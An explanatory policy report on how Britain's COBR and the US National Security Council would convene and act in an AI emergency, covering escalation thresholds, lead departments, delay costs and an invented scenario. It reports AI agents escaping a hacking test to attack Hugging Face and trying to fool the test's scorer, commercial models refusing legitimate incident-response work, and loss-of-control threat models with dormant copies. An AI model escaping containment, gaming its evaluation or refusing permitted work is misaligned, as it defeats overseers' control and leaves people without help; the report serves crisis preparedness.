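# How national security councils and COBR would handle an AI emergency

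## What crisis committees do, and what an AI emergency would ask of them

A standing crisis body is a permanent arrangement at the centre of government for bringing ministers or senior officials together in an emergency. The best known are the US National Security Council and Britain's COBR (often "Cobra"). The Council, which Congress created in 1947, is the president's forum for security decisions. COBR, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms in Whitehall, began as an emergency situation centre after the 1972 miners' strike, according to *COBR (COBRA)*, a guide from the Institute for Government, a London think tank. British ministers have since met there over terrorist attacks, floods and Covid-19. Researchers now ask whether such bodies could cope with an emergency caused by an AI system or by people misusing one.

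### What the committee is for

Under *The Amber Book* (2025), the UK government's crisis manual, local services deal with most incidents themselves. If an incident is too big for them, a lead government department takes over, usually the one that already makes policy on that risk. The centre of government steps in when one department's powers are not enough or the consequences affect several departments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, COBR decided to close British airspace immediately. The Institute for Government recounts that Richard Wilson, the cabinet secretary, chaired the meeting until ministers arrived.

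Each department knows only part of what is happening, so people in such a meeting have to pool what they know. COBR's staff maintain a single account of the facts, the "Commonly Recognised Information Picture", so that ministers do not argue from different numbers. The committee also has to settle disputes. Suppose intruders are inside a hospital network. The police may want the machines left running so that they can trace the intruders, while health officials want everything off. Both have good reasons, but neither can overrule the other, so someone above them has to choose. The British chair therefore acts for the government as a whole, and decisions ministers make there bind all their colleagues. The committee then has to give each department its task and check the result. George Eustice, a junior minister during the floods of 2014, remembered COBR as a way to "get things moving" after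 the Christmas break had left local authorities unprepared.

COBR's ministerial committee has no fixed membership and exists only while it is meeting. The COBR Unit, a permanent team of Cabinet Office officials, supports it. These officials keep watch day and night, look for emergencies that may arise soon, and run the response, using data from a National Situation Centre. The United States has a similar split between the National Security Council and the White House staff who serve it.

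Governments pay for permanent crisis staff because improvised teams do badly. *'Significant overhaul is needed'*, in Civil Service World, describes a once-secret British review of a system in which departments relied largely on themselves. Policy specialists spent their time on tasks common to every crisis, nobody carried experience from one crisis to the next, and busy day jobs took priority over preparation. Ministers cannot provide the continuity themselves. *How to Succeed in the Senior Civil Service* quotes Sir David Omand, a former British security chief, warning them that decisions in a crisis come "much faster than you have been used to".

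Charles Clarke, home secretary during the 2005 London bombings, cautioned that COBR can take up the energy of the people running the operation, and senior police officers made the same complaint. This would matter more in an AI emergency, where the few engineers who understand a model may be the same ones trying to stop it.

### Four kinds of AI emergency

An AI emergency is an event in which an AI system or its misuse causes or threatens serious harm, and in which a delay of hours or days changes the outcome. The condition about delay decides most cases. A faulty algorithm that cuts off people's benefits can ruin lives, but it does not qualify, because a cabinet committee meeting tonight would add little to what one department could do this month. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same threshold, "time-sensitive" threats to national security.

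*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) sets the minimum harm for an AI catastrophe at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. It also notes that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Crisis committees meet over much less serious harm, and British law treats an event that only might cause serious damage as an emergency.

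**Loss of control** means that an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily stop or correct it. Specialists differ over how severe an incident must be to qualify. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research institute RAND, require that human oversight fail to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses the stricter definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher also distinguishes adversarial cases, where a system works against the people containing it, from accidental ones, such as many AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their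 own) competing for resources faster than anyone can supervise.

In a milder case in July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a sealed environment when agents found a flaw in an internal software service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers from the nonprofit evaluator METR and from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had talked to each other on an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Those 700 seem mainly to have been looking for clues about how to fool the test's automatic scorer. The incident comes close to meeting RAND's definition but does not meet the stricter one, since the attack wound down as the agents' test runs ended.

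**Theft of a powerful model** means theft of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Whoever holds a copy can run the model without its maker's permission or safeguards, and nobody can recall it. Wasil and colleagues warn that such a theft could badly undermine a government's ability to respond. Officials can act usefully while the copying is under way and just after it, when investigators may still find where the files went. Models can also be imitated slowly. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese firms of extracting American models' abilities through millions of queries since at least late 2024. That may do as much strategic damage as a theft, but it happens too gradually to have one decisive moment.

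**An attack carried out with AI** has a human culprit, at least in principle. Hugging Face's engineers thought they had encountered such an attack in July. They described many thousands of automated actions, run from many short-lived machines by an attacker whose model they could not identify. In a biological attack, by contrast, someone would talk a public model past its safeguards, and the first physical sign might appear weeks later in a hospital.

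**Discovery of a dangerous capability** differs from the other three because no harm has yet occurred. A developer, or a government tester such as the UK's AI Security Institute, learns that a model can do something nobody had prepared for. Developers' own policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists the typical ones: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, autonomous replication, and automated AI research. Those policies govern what the company does next, but the United States has no federal plan for what the government should do, according to the policy group The Future Society. The urgency depends on who has access to the model. Officials may have days to think if it is still in a laboratory, but they are already late if it is public.

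### Why these are harder to see than a flood

Forecasters can often give a week's notice of severe weather, and anyone can see a flood. A terrorist attack may come without warning, but it is obvious once it has happened. An AI emergency may be harder to recognise, because the logs, the model and the people who can interpret them are inside a private company, and even the company may not realise there is an emergency.

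AI agents compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported an AI-driven intrusion of unknown origin; the company had also gone to law enforcement. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, told Hugging Face on the 20th and told the public on the 21st. A minister who called a meeting on the 17th would have heard from a victim with no suspect, because OpenAI, which held the explanation, had not yet made the connection. OpenAI later accepted that some early signals could have triggered a quicker response.

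The cause of an incident determines which department leads the response, but it may be unclear at first. A foreign intelligence service, a criminal gang with a stolen model and a laboratory test gone wrong can leave much the same traces at the victim's end. The first calls for diplomats, the second for detectives and the third for contacting the laboratory. Finding the cause can be slow even when the laboratory cooperates. METR's investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they gave much of the reading to AI agents they described as often unreliable. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that a full inquiry into such an incident could take weeks or months, and a crisis committee will have to act well before then.

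Speed is another difficulty. The July intruders moved through several of Hugging Face's internal clusters over a weekend. The defenders kept up by using AI to read more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would usually take days. The commercial models they tried first refused the work because their safeguards could not tell an incident responder from an attacker, so Hugging Face switched to a freely downloadable model on its own machines. A government team without such a model ready could have the same problem.

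An AI emergency could present all of these features on the same day, though none is wholly new. Private firms also hold the evidence in ordinary cyberattacks, and a new virus spreads before anyone understands it.

### What delay costs

Suppose a harm, such as the number of copies of a runaway program or of machines under an attacker's control, doubles every T hours. A delay of D hours then multiplies the harm by 2^(D/T). If the doubling time is 6 hours, a 24-hour delay allows four doublings, or sixteenfold growth. The figures below are illustrative.

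| Doubling time | 12-hour delay | 24-hour delay | 48-hour delay | 72-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 4 times | 16 times | 256 times | 4,096 times |
| 12 hours | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times | 64 times |
| 24 hours | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| 72 hours | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2 times |

The late hours add the most harm. In the sixteenfold case, harm reaches eight times its starting size after 18 hours, then doubles in the last six. The formula also gives a deadline. If responders could still handle ten times the present harm, they have T × log₂(10) hours, or about 3.3 doubling times. For a 6-hour doubling time, that is roughly 20 hours.

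D has to cover the whole delay, including the time taken to notice the problem, tell the government, convene, decide and carry out the decision. A committee that can meet within the hour saves very little time if the company takes a week to notice. In the OpenAI case, the agents first reached the internet on 8 July, and the company concluded twelve days later that its own systems were probably behind the break-in.

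Steady doubling is a strong assumption, though, and it did not hold in the same incident. More than 50 agents found the message board within a few hours of the first message. Had they kept multiplying at that rate, the count would have passed 1,200 within another few hours. It took days, because newcomers arrived in steps as OpenAI launched batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, and activity fell when many runs ended on the 12th. Growth also flattens once an attacker runs out of vulnerable machines or computing power. The formula does not fit a theft, where the loss comes all at once, or a dangerous capability still confined to a laboratory, where nothing grows until the model gets out.

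At the other extreme, if the doubling time is a few minutes, no committee can act in time. Gruetzemacher accepts that some losses of control could outrun human decisions, and recommends circuit breakers for accidental ones. These are automatic cut-offs that engineers install beforehand, like the trading halts on a stock exchange. Ministers would then have to agree in advance who may install them and what triggers them.

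### Five questions for any crisis body

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) suggest imagining that an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers today, then asking who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult, and what legal powers it would need. Adding convening and the aftermath turns their exercise into five questions that can be asked about any crisis body and any case.

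1. Who finds out, and who must tell the body?
2. Who can convene it, and how fast?
3. Who is in the room, and who prepares the facts?
4. What can it order?
5. How does it hand over when the crisis outlasts the first days?

Somani and colleagues found that detecting AI incidents depends on developers' own testing and monitoring, with little independent checking, and that there is no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. A legal duty to report incidents helps only if whoever receives the reports can use them.

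Whether a crisis committee convenes depends partly on formal powers and partly on whether the officials on watch recognise an emergency. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the UK's risk register treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-running pressure, and not as a potential sudden event. A duty officer who receives an unusual phone call about AI therefore has little to compare it with.

In an AI emergency, unlike a flood, the committee's best-informed witness is also an interested party. The company whose model is misbehaving has customers, investors and possible lawsuits to think about. A committee without its own specialists to check the company's account has to take it on trust.

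A COBR decision binds ministers and their departments, but switching off a private data centre takes a legal power or the owner's consent. In a pilot exercise, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 government capabilities, from a list of 65, against 28 scenarios. They judged that all but one of the 13 needed advance preparation, and that some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 at once. At most two people rated each capability, and the researchers treat the numbers as tentative. Even so, a government is unlikely to gain a power overnight if nobody has prepared it.

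In other crises, emergency committees routinely hand over once the acute phase has passed. During Covid-19, the British government set up separate strategy and operations committees at that point. With AI, it may be hard to tell when the acute phase is over. Gruetzemacher argues that a hostile system could leave dormant copies behind, and that lifting containment before removing the threat would restart the emergency. OpenAI took a compromised service offline on 5 July, put in fixes and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, but the next day agents began getting out through a different flaw. A committee that stands down therefore needs to leave someone in place who can keep checking.

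## COBR: how the British government convenes and escalates

The UK government's Amber Book describes three tiers of emergency response: local responders, a lead government department and COBR. They follow the principle of subsidiarity, under which people make decisions at the lowest appropriate level and coordinate at the highest necessary one. A council dealing with a flood continues to do so after COBR meets, and central government provides what the council lacks. For example, when floods cut the Cumbrian town of Workington in two in November 2009, 200 Army specialists built a temporary bridge.

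It is hard to say who the local responders would be in an AI emergency. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Britain's main emergency-planning law, puts full planning duties on the emergency services, councils and NHS bodies. Utilities and transport companies have lighter duties to cooperate and share information. The Amber Book's examples of the two groups include no AI developers or cloud-computing firms, although their engineers would often be the first people able to act. The UK government's appendices to the manual describe a duty officer at the local government ministry who takes calls from councils and other local responders day and night. Each department is left to build its own links with companies.

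### What moves an event up a tier

Four features make an event more likely to be escalated to central government. Impact combines the scope, scale and duration of the harm. Complexity includes novelty and uncertainty, as with a virus whose spread nobody yet understands. External scrutiny means that Parliament, the press and the public expect national leadership. Context includes a malicious cause, a second crisis under way or an election. For example, evidence that a hostile state was interfering in a general election could take the matter straight to central government.

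The Amber Book gives guiding thresholds for convening COBR. They include consequences across the nation and across several sectors, serious disruption to everyday life, a lead department that can no longer cope, high media interest, and a rare event that departs from existing plans. An unreleased AI model that began copying itself would count as rare and might be beyond any one department. But most of the other thresholds measure visible damage, and at first nothing would have stopped working and no journalist would know.

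Two provisions soften this. Officials assess whether an incident involves or threatens serious harm. The manual has no presumption in favour of activating COBR, but it advises that in cases of doubt it is generally better to activate and stand down later. Officials could therefore convene COBR early for an AI emergency under the existing rules, but they are not obliged to, and they would first have to recognise the danger.

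The manual also distinguishes rising tide crises, which give days, weeks or months of warning, from rapid onset crises, which give little or none. The label affects how fast officials take the remaining steps. The manual gives a cyberattack on the health system as an example of rapid onset. A dangerous capability discovered in a laboratory looks more like a rising tide, at least until somebody steals or releases the model.

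### From the first report to the first meeting

The Cabinet Office usually learns of an incident from a department or agency, from local responders or from the media. Its National Security Watchkeepers also monitor public sources around the clock, and some response plans contain agreed triggers for contacting the Cabinet Office. An AI company would most naturally reach it through a department or the AI Security Institute. An agreed trigger would be faster, but it would have to be written into a response plan beforehand.

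Cabinet Office officials then assess the scale of the incident by considering how many sectors it affects, whether the lead department can cope, and how much interest Parliament, the press and the public are taking. The lead department can ask for COBR or the Cabinet Office can propose it, but the Prime Minister's Office decides. That gives the centre control over a step that diverts the whole government's attention, but it also adds an office between the first warning and the first meeting. In practice officials can start without politicians, as they did on 11 September 2001.

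Once the decision to convene COBR has been made, the Cabinet Office agrees the time, agenda and attendance with the chair and sends out a calling notice. The Amber Book sets no deadline for the first meeting. The Institute for Government says timing may depend on ministers' availability, although the Ministerial Code, which governs ministers' conduct, gives Cabinet committees precedence over nearly all their other business. A minister who cannot attend may, if the chair agrees, send a junior with authority to commit the department.

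COBR's officials normally meet first, as COBR(O), to work out which questions need a minister. Ministers then meet as COBR(M), usually chaired by the prime minister, a Cabinet Office minister or the lead department's secretary of state. The officials' chair may be the cabinet secretary (Britain's most senior civil servant), the national security adviser or a deputy, or one of two officials whose jobs exist for the crisis.

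One of these is the Crisis Senior Responsible Owner, the main adviser to the minister in charge. The owner must be at least a director, a senior civil service grade, and should know the subject and have crisis training. They can take interim decisions until ministers next meet, which could matter a good deal in an AI emergency. If there is no obvious candidate, the cabinet secretary does the job until a suitable official takes over. The other is the COBR Response Director, who runs the supporting staff.

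*The Little Amber Book* (2025), the UK government's summary of its crisis manual, lists a plan for telling the public among COBR's first priorities. The chair can invite people from outside central government, and the manual encourages bringing in operational staff with first-hand knowledge. An AI developer's engineers could therefore brief ministers directly.

### The staff and their clock

Since 2025 the COBR Unit has been part of a larger COBR Directorate, which also handles long-term preparation, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a report on the plan's first year. The report's examples of incidents that COBR supported in 2025 and 2026 include storms, heatwaves, two terrorist attacks, conflict in the Middle East, a meningitis outbreak in Kent and a hantavirus outbreak on a ship, but no AI incidents or cyberattacks.

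During a crisis the secretariat always has three teams, which the Amber Book calls cells. The situation cell collects reports from departments and assembles the Commonly Recognised Information Picture. Analysts from the National Situation Centre work inside this cell, which is also supposed to challenge figures that look wrong. The policy cell takes minutes, prepares options for ministers and sends back to departments any questions they ought to settle themselves. The operations cell runs the rosters, rooms and computers.

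The director can add specialist teams for communications, law, intelligence or commercial work. An AI team could join in the same way without changing the structure, if the specialists existed and had security clearance.

Scientific advice comes through SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, which the government's chief scientific adviser usually chairs. SAGE does not make decisions. The chief adviser can also call a precautionary meeting before anyone activates COBR, and did so in 2024 when bird flu spread among livestock in the United States. That meeting brought in outside experts and discussed thresholds for further action. A similar meeting would suit the discovery of a dangerous AI capability, when the government may have a few days and needs to know what would make the situation an emergency.

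The manual's only detailed timetable is indicative and starts on day two. If the secretariat gathers at 7am, departments report by 8am, staff issue the information picture at 9am and officials meet at 10am. Departments report again by noon, staff issue a second picture at 1pm and ministers meet at 2pm.

By then the ministers' figures are at least two hours old. That delay hardly matters in a flood, but if an AI system's spread doubles every six hours, the problem has grown by about a quarter since departments reported, and ministers are not due to meet again for another day. The manual allows COBR to work around the clock at the start of a crisis, which an AI emergency of this kind would require.

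### What the committee can order

COBR's decisions bind ministers, but no Act of Parliament gives the committee powers of its own. Ministers have to carry out its decisions using the powers of their own offices. Under the Carltona principle, officials can often exercise those powers in a minister's name, so departments can start work without waiting for the minister to sign every instruction.

Having everyone in one place removes some paperwork. If COBR asks for military help and a defence minister is there to accept, the department in need does not have to make a separate ministerial request, though it must still confirm the details in writing and agree to pay. Departments also still need the Treasury's prior consent for spending that is novel or contentious, and much crisis spending is both. A department might therefore need consent before it could hire a private incident-response firm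 or rent a large amount of computing power overnight.

COBR is most limited when no minister has the necessary power, such as the power to make a company shut down a model. Emergency regulations under the 2004 Act are the last resort, and no government had ever used them by April 2025, when the Cabinet Office published the manual.

### When the crisis outlasts COBR

COBR should typically run for no more than three or four weeks. According to the Amber Book, long use ties up the people who would otherwise be watching for the next crisis and takes up senior officials' limited time. Before standing COBR down, officials consider whether the response has met its objectives, whether the situation could soon flare up again, and whether a suitable body is ready to take over.

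A flowchart in the UK government's print edition sets out a few options for the handover from COBR. If the problem needs no lasting response, or existing bodies have the means to manage it, it goes back to the lead department. If existing bodies are suitable but lack capacity, they get more staff. If no existing body fits, the prime minister can create new Cabinet committees. The usual model has a Strategy committee, chaired by the prime minister, to set direction and an Operations committee, under a Cabinet Office minister, to make sure departments deliver. A central team under a very senior official would support both. COBR stays available in case the crisis becomes acute again.

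If Gruetzemacher is right about dormant copies, the condition about a flare-up would be hard to meet with AI. The manual calls events that settle and then return "rolling crises" and gives repeated strikes as its example, but ministers usually know when the next strike is due. Two of the three exits also depend on an existing body that can take on the problem.

### Who would lead on AI

The UK government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (2023) lists the official leads for 46 types of emergency, from drought to industrial action, but has no entry for AI. The government left out a small number of risks for security reasons, so an AI entry may exist but be classified. The public list also has no single lead for cyberattacks or major software failures, because responsibility depends on which sector is affected. The table below is an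 interpretation of how the list applies to the four kinds of AI emergency, not official policy.

| Emergency | Nearest public entry | Likely lead in England |
|---|---|---|
| AI-driven attack on banks | Disruption of financial services | Treasury |
| AI-driven attack on hospitals | Disruption of health and social care | Department of Health and Social Care |
| Release of a pathogen made with AI's help | Malicious biological release | Home Office, in most cases |
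| Loss of control | None, unless it disrupts a listed sector | Unclear |
| Theft of a powerful model | None | Unclear |
| Discovery of a dangerous capability | None | Unclear |

Even in the table's clearer rows, it can be hard to tell at first which department should lead. The health department leads on natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, while the Home Office usually leads on a deliberate release. Doctors who saw the first patients might not know which of these had caused the illness. The lead can change as facts emerge, but a change in the first days would delay the response.

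The gap follows from the government's treatment of AI as a chronic risk. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) groups AI with climate change and antibiotic resistance, separately from acute risks, which are distinct events that need a sudden emergency response. Chronic risks are covered in the Chronic Risks Analysis of July 2025, and under the Amber Book none of them has a lead department because each cuts across so many departments. In its resilience plan of the same month, the government promises planning, through a lead department, for every risk in the classified National Security Risk Assessment, on which the public register is based. That promise does not cover risks that appear only in the Chronic Risks Analysis.

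AI enters the emergency system indirectly. Departments responsible for acute risks have to show how chronic risks, including AI, could make them worse. The 2026 register also added two risks to data infrastructure and a "digital resilience failure", which draws on the global IT outage of July 2024. This approach should work fairly well for attacks carried out with AI, since a bank needs much the same help whether a person or an AI wrote the malicious code. It works less well for a loss of control or a stolen model, where responders would have to deal with the AI system itself and may have no damaged sector to start from.

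Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept its own AI risk register, which included loss-of-control scenarios. That made the department the natural candidate to lead in February 2026, since the lead usually goes to the department that already makes policy on the risk.

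The published list predates the July 2026 reorganisation of departments and still names the Department for Levelling Up, which had already been renamed by the time the Amber Book appeared. By the same rule, the claim to lead on AI passes to whichever department now holds AI policy. Unless someone confirms in advance which department that is, a duty officer will have to work it out from an old list.

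If it is unclear on the day which department should lead, the Cabinet Office coordinates the response and advises the prime minister on which one to appoint. This fallback is sensible, and choosing a department might take only an hour or so. The bigger problem is that a department appointed that day will have done none of the preparation expected of a lead department, which is supposed to write the response plan, set warning signs, run exercises and pick a suitable senior official beforehand.

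Ministers could settle the question beforehand in the National Security Council (Resilience), a Cabinet committee that oversees preparation rather than crisis response. In the foreword to the UK government's *UK National Risk Register 2025* (2025), the minister who chaired the government's dedicated resilience committee presents it as one of several immediate steps to strengthen the system, along with outside experts to challenge the classified risk assessments and a national programme of exercises. Such a committee could name a lead for AI, or decide who may order an automatic cut-off, without the pressure of a live incident. The AI Taskforce and the Cabinet committee on AI, both from 2026, could now also claim responsibility for these decisions.

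### Whether one department should lead at all

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, in July 2024, went further by calling on the government to abolish the lead-department model for whole-system emergencies, meaning those that affect every part of national life, and to make the Cabinet Office responsible for preparing for them. In a pandemic, for example, a health ministry can plan for hospital beds, but other departments are responsible for dealing with closed schools, lost wages and empty shop shelves, and the health ministry cannot make them prepare.

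The government kept the model. The Cabinet Office argues that it gives a clear line of accountability and puts the people with the most relevant expertise, relationships and powers in charge. Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, gave a UK Parliament committee a legal argument for it: departments hold the statutory powers and oversee the public agencies, so the centre has to work through them anyway unless Parliament moves those powers elsewhere.

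The UK government's *Module 1 Implementation Update UKG UK COVID 19 Inquiry Response* cites the Amber Book, which now gives the Cabinet Office the lead in responding to whole-system emergencies. For planning, the Cabinet Office is co-sponsor with the department that owns the risk. In the update, the government also promised to set out lead departments' duties more fully by the end of 2025.

McGuinness's argument is strong for floods or power cuts, where a department has powers, staff and years of dealings with the industry. The government's defence is weaker for AI because it assumes that a department has day-to-day charge of the risk, and nobody has had to name one while AI is labelled a chronic risk. The compromise has the same weakness, since the Cabinet Office cannot co-sponsor a plan with an owner that does not exist. Abolishing the model would not produce AI expertise or new legal powers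 either. Naming an owner for sudden AI emergencies would be a smaller step and would meet much of the Inquiry's concern in this area.

### An invented Saturday

The following incident and its times are invented. AI agents escape from a British developer's test at 1am and start taking over rented cloud machines. They control 200 at first, and the number doubles every six hours.

| Time | What happens | Machines affected |
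|---|---|---|
| 01:00 | The agents escape | 200 |
| 05:00 | The developer's on-call engineer notices odd traffic and starts checking | About 320 |
| 07:00 | The developer phones the AI Security Institute, and a hospital reports to the health department that its booking system has failed | 400 |
| 08:30 | Cabinet Office officials connect the two reports and begin an assessment | About 480 |
| 10:00 | The Prime Minister's Office activates COBR | About 570 |
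| 12:00 | Officials meet as COBR(O) | About 710 |
| 14:00 | Ministers meet as COBR(M) | About 900 |
| 15:00 | Cloud companies cut off the machines at the government's request | About 1,000 |

Everyone in this scenario does a reasonable job. Two reports reach different parts of government at about the same time, and the Cabinet Office takes 90 minutes to see that they are connected. The 8:30 assessment is difficult because one hospital is in trouble, the press knows nothing, and the technical account comes entirely from the company. Under the thresholds, an official could justify waiting for wider disruption, but this one follows the advice to activate when in doubt.

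Three departments then have a claim to lead. The health department is responsible for the damaged hospital, the department in charge of AI policy knows the developer, and the Home Office would take over if criminals turned out to be responsible. The Cabinet Office coordinates in the meantime, with the cabinet secretary acting as the senior official, so the noon meeting can go ahead before a lead department is chosen. The situation cell has had two hours to produce an information picture, and most of it relies on what the developer has said.

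At noon officials already want the machines off, but they wait for ministers because police want to preserve evidence and the health department fears that a sudden cut-off will take down other hospital services. This is a proper question for COBR(M) because it sets one public interest against another. The number of machines grows by almost 200 while officials wait. The cabinet secretary could have made an interim decision, which would have been easier if ministers had agreed beforehand what officials may do in such a case.

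Six of the 14 hours between escape and cut-off pass before anyone in government knows. If the developer had called at 5am, every later step had happened two hours earlier, and officials had acted straight after their own meeting, the cut-off would have come at about 11am, with some 630 machines affected. If the developer had arranged in advance for its cloud suppliers to cut off suspect machines on request, the engineer could have had it done by 6am, with about 360 affected. The earliest cut-off therefore comes from acting at the lowest level, as subsidiarity would suggest, but only if the company has prepared for it. COBR would still have had to restore a hospital, settle a dispute over evidence and inform the public.

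It would also have had to keep working through the night. If the 3pm cut-off had missed 50 machines and ministers had not met again until 2pm on Sunday, they would have faced about 710.

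## The US National Security Council: committees, staff and who calls the meeting

The National Security Council has a firmer legal basis than COBR but fewer published rules for emergencies. Congress created it in the National Security Act of 1947. Under the Act, the Council advises the president on how domestic, foreign and military policy fit together where national security is at stake. It cannot itself order departments or companies to act. The president decides, and departments then act under their own legal powers.

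### What the 1947 Act settles

The Act, as amended, names seven members: the president, the vice president, the secretaries of state, the treasury, defense and energy, and the director of the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. It allows the president to add others and provides for a staff under an executive secretary. Congress added the pandemic seat after Covid-19 and could likewise add one for a specialist in AI emergencies, but the seat would not give its holder the right to call a meeting.

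The president decides almost everything else, including how often the Council meets, which committees sit beneath it and who chairs them. The Act does not create the post of National Security Advisor, the president's chief aide on national security, and the president fills it without a Senate vote.

The Congressional Research Service (2017), which advises Congress, notes that new presidents usually settle these questions in a memorandum early in their term. The rules can change quickly. Donald Trump issued one such memorandum on 28 January 2017 and replaced it on 4 April, according to a list kept by the Federation of American Scientists. On the first day of his second term, he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Organization of the National Security Council* (2025), known as NSPM-1, and revoked Joe Biden's 2021 rules. A president could create a special procedure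 for AI emergencies by signing a similar memorandum, and a successor could revoke it the same way.

### Four levels of meeting

NSPM-1 gives the Council four levels. Officials at the lower levels work out the options and pass whatever they cannot settle to the level above.

| Level | Who runs it | Who normally attends | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Council | The president chairs, or can name a Cabinet-level official to chair in his absence | The seven members named in law, plus the attorney general, the interior secretary, the White House chief of staff and the National Security Advisor | Advises the president, who decides |
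| Principals Committee | The National Security Advisor convenes and chairs | Cabinet-level officials whom the Advisor invites | Settles matters on which its voting members agree |
| Deputies Committee | The Principal Deputy National Security Advisor convenes and chairs | The deputy heads of State, Treasury, Defense, Justice and Energy, and the vice president's security adviser | Prepares decisions for the levels above, takes some itself and checks that departments carry them out |
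| Policy Coordination Committees | Council staff chair | Mostly assistant secretaries from the departments | Do the daily work of developing options and following up decisions |

The director of national intelligence, the head of the CIA and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff normally attend the top two levels without a vote. Their deputies do the same at the Deputies Committee.

The Principals Committee acts by consensus. Every voting member present has to back the same option or formally abstain, and if one objects, the question goes to the full Council. Members vote separately on whether the president needs to be involved, and one objection is enough to involve him. They can leave him out when the law, or the president himself, has already given a secretary the authority to decide.

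This rule could work well in a fast emergency. If only the attorney general wants compromised machines left running as evidence, the dispute can go straight to the president without hours of argument. But the president must be reachable, and may be hearing about the technical problem for the first time.

None of the Council's regular members has AI as a main responsibility. The Commerce Department contains the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with their developers, but the commerce secretary is not a member. The president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director are not members either. Horizon, which places technical specialists in federal offices, recounts in *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* that the Director's office reportedly led much of the drafting of the administration's 2026 executive order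 on AI. The National Security Advisor can ask any senior official in the executive branch to attend, so the gap may be quick to fill if someone knows whom to invite. NSPM-1 has no equivalent of the British advice to bring in operational staff with first-hand knowledge, such as a developer's engineers.

### Who can call a meeting

The president can summon the Council whenever he likes, and the National Security Advisor can likewise summon the principals. NSPM-1 contains no emergency procedure beyond that. It sets no deadline for a first meeting and no threshold of harm, and it gives agencies and companies no agreed way to trigger a meeting. It mentions exigent circumstances only as a reason to give principals or deputies extra time to dispute the minutes.

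A voting member can propose an agenda item, but the chair decides whether to take it. A treasury secretary who had heard from several banks about an AI-driven attack could ask for a meeting and be refused. A Cabinet secretary would probably then call the president, which a mid-level official at a testing agency could not do.

The Homeland Security Advisor also has a claim to call meetings. When the subject is homeland security, the Council can meet as the Homeland Security Council, with the Homeland Security Advisor taking over the National Security Advisor's duties and the secretary of homeland security joining the members. The two advisers agree beforehand which topics belong there. The law firm Akin Gump's *President Trump Changes National Security Council to Align with New Priorities* (2025) highlights this partial merger as a change from Biden's system.

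An AI emergency could fall under national security or homeland security. The theft of a model by a foreign intelligence service looks like national security, and an attack on American hospitals looks like homeland security. Agents that escape from an American company's test could be either. If the advisers have not already agreed which of them handles AI, they will have to decide during the emergency. Britain has a similar uncertainty over the lead department, but the American problem should be easier to fix because the two advisers work in the same building and can settle it in a conversation.

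The National Security Advisor can also delegate the power to convene and chair the Principals Committee to another Council attendee or a senior White House policy official. He could choose someone for AI emergencies now, without a new law or memorandum. That person could then convene the principals at any hour without first having to reach him.

The first warning would probably reach the White House through the Situation Room, a set of secure conference rooms and a watch centre beneath the West Wing. President Kennedy's staff set it up in 1961, after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, to get information to him faster. Duty officers, many of them on loan from the armed forces and intelligence agencies, work there day and night. They read incoming reports, alert senior staff to serious ones and connect secure calls between officials. Like the Cabinet Office's watchkeepers, they pass information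 on and leave the decisions to others. They would find a cloud company's report of odd traffic on its servers much harder to judge than a missile launch, which is a familiar kind of event, and the duty officer would need to know which specialist to wake.

COBR operates only when activated, although a permanent unit keeps it ready, whereas the National Security Council always exists and its staff work on policy every day. When a crisis starts, the Council's staff may already know the subject and the people who handle it in each department, while COBR's secretariat depends on the lead department for that knowledge. The Council can also hold its first meeting without anyone having to judge whether the event is serious enough to activate it. COBR has the advantage of an established routine, with ready-made teams, a single account of the facts and a model timetable for the day. NSPM-1 offers nothing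 comparable because it mainly sets rules for making policy. American agencies manage operations elsewhere, for example in the temporary Unified Coordination Groups they form for major cyber incidents.

### The staff cuts of 2025

In May 2025 the Council had a staff of about 350. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that Trump and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting National Security Advisor, would cut it to about half that size and transfer many of its powers to the State and Defense departments. The plan would have left roughly 175 people to cover subjects ranging from Ukraine to pandemics. Officials said those who left would move to other government jobs. More than 100 people went on administrative leave, according to CiberCuba's *Marco Rubio's assistant is promoted to the top national security position* (2026).

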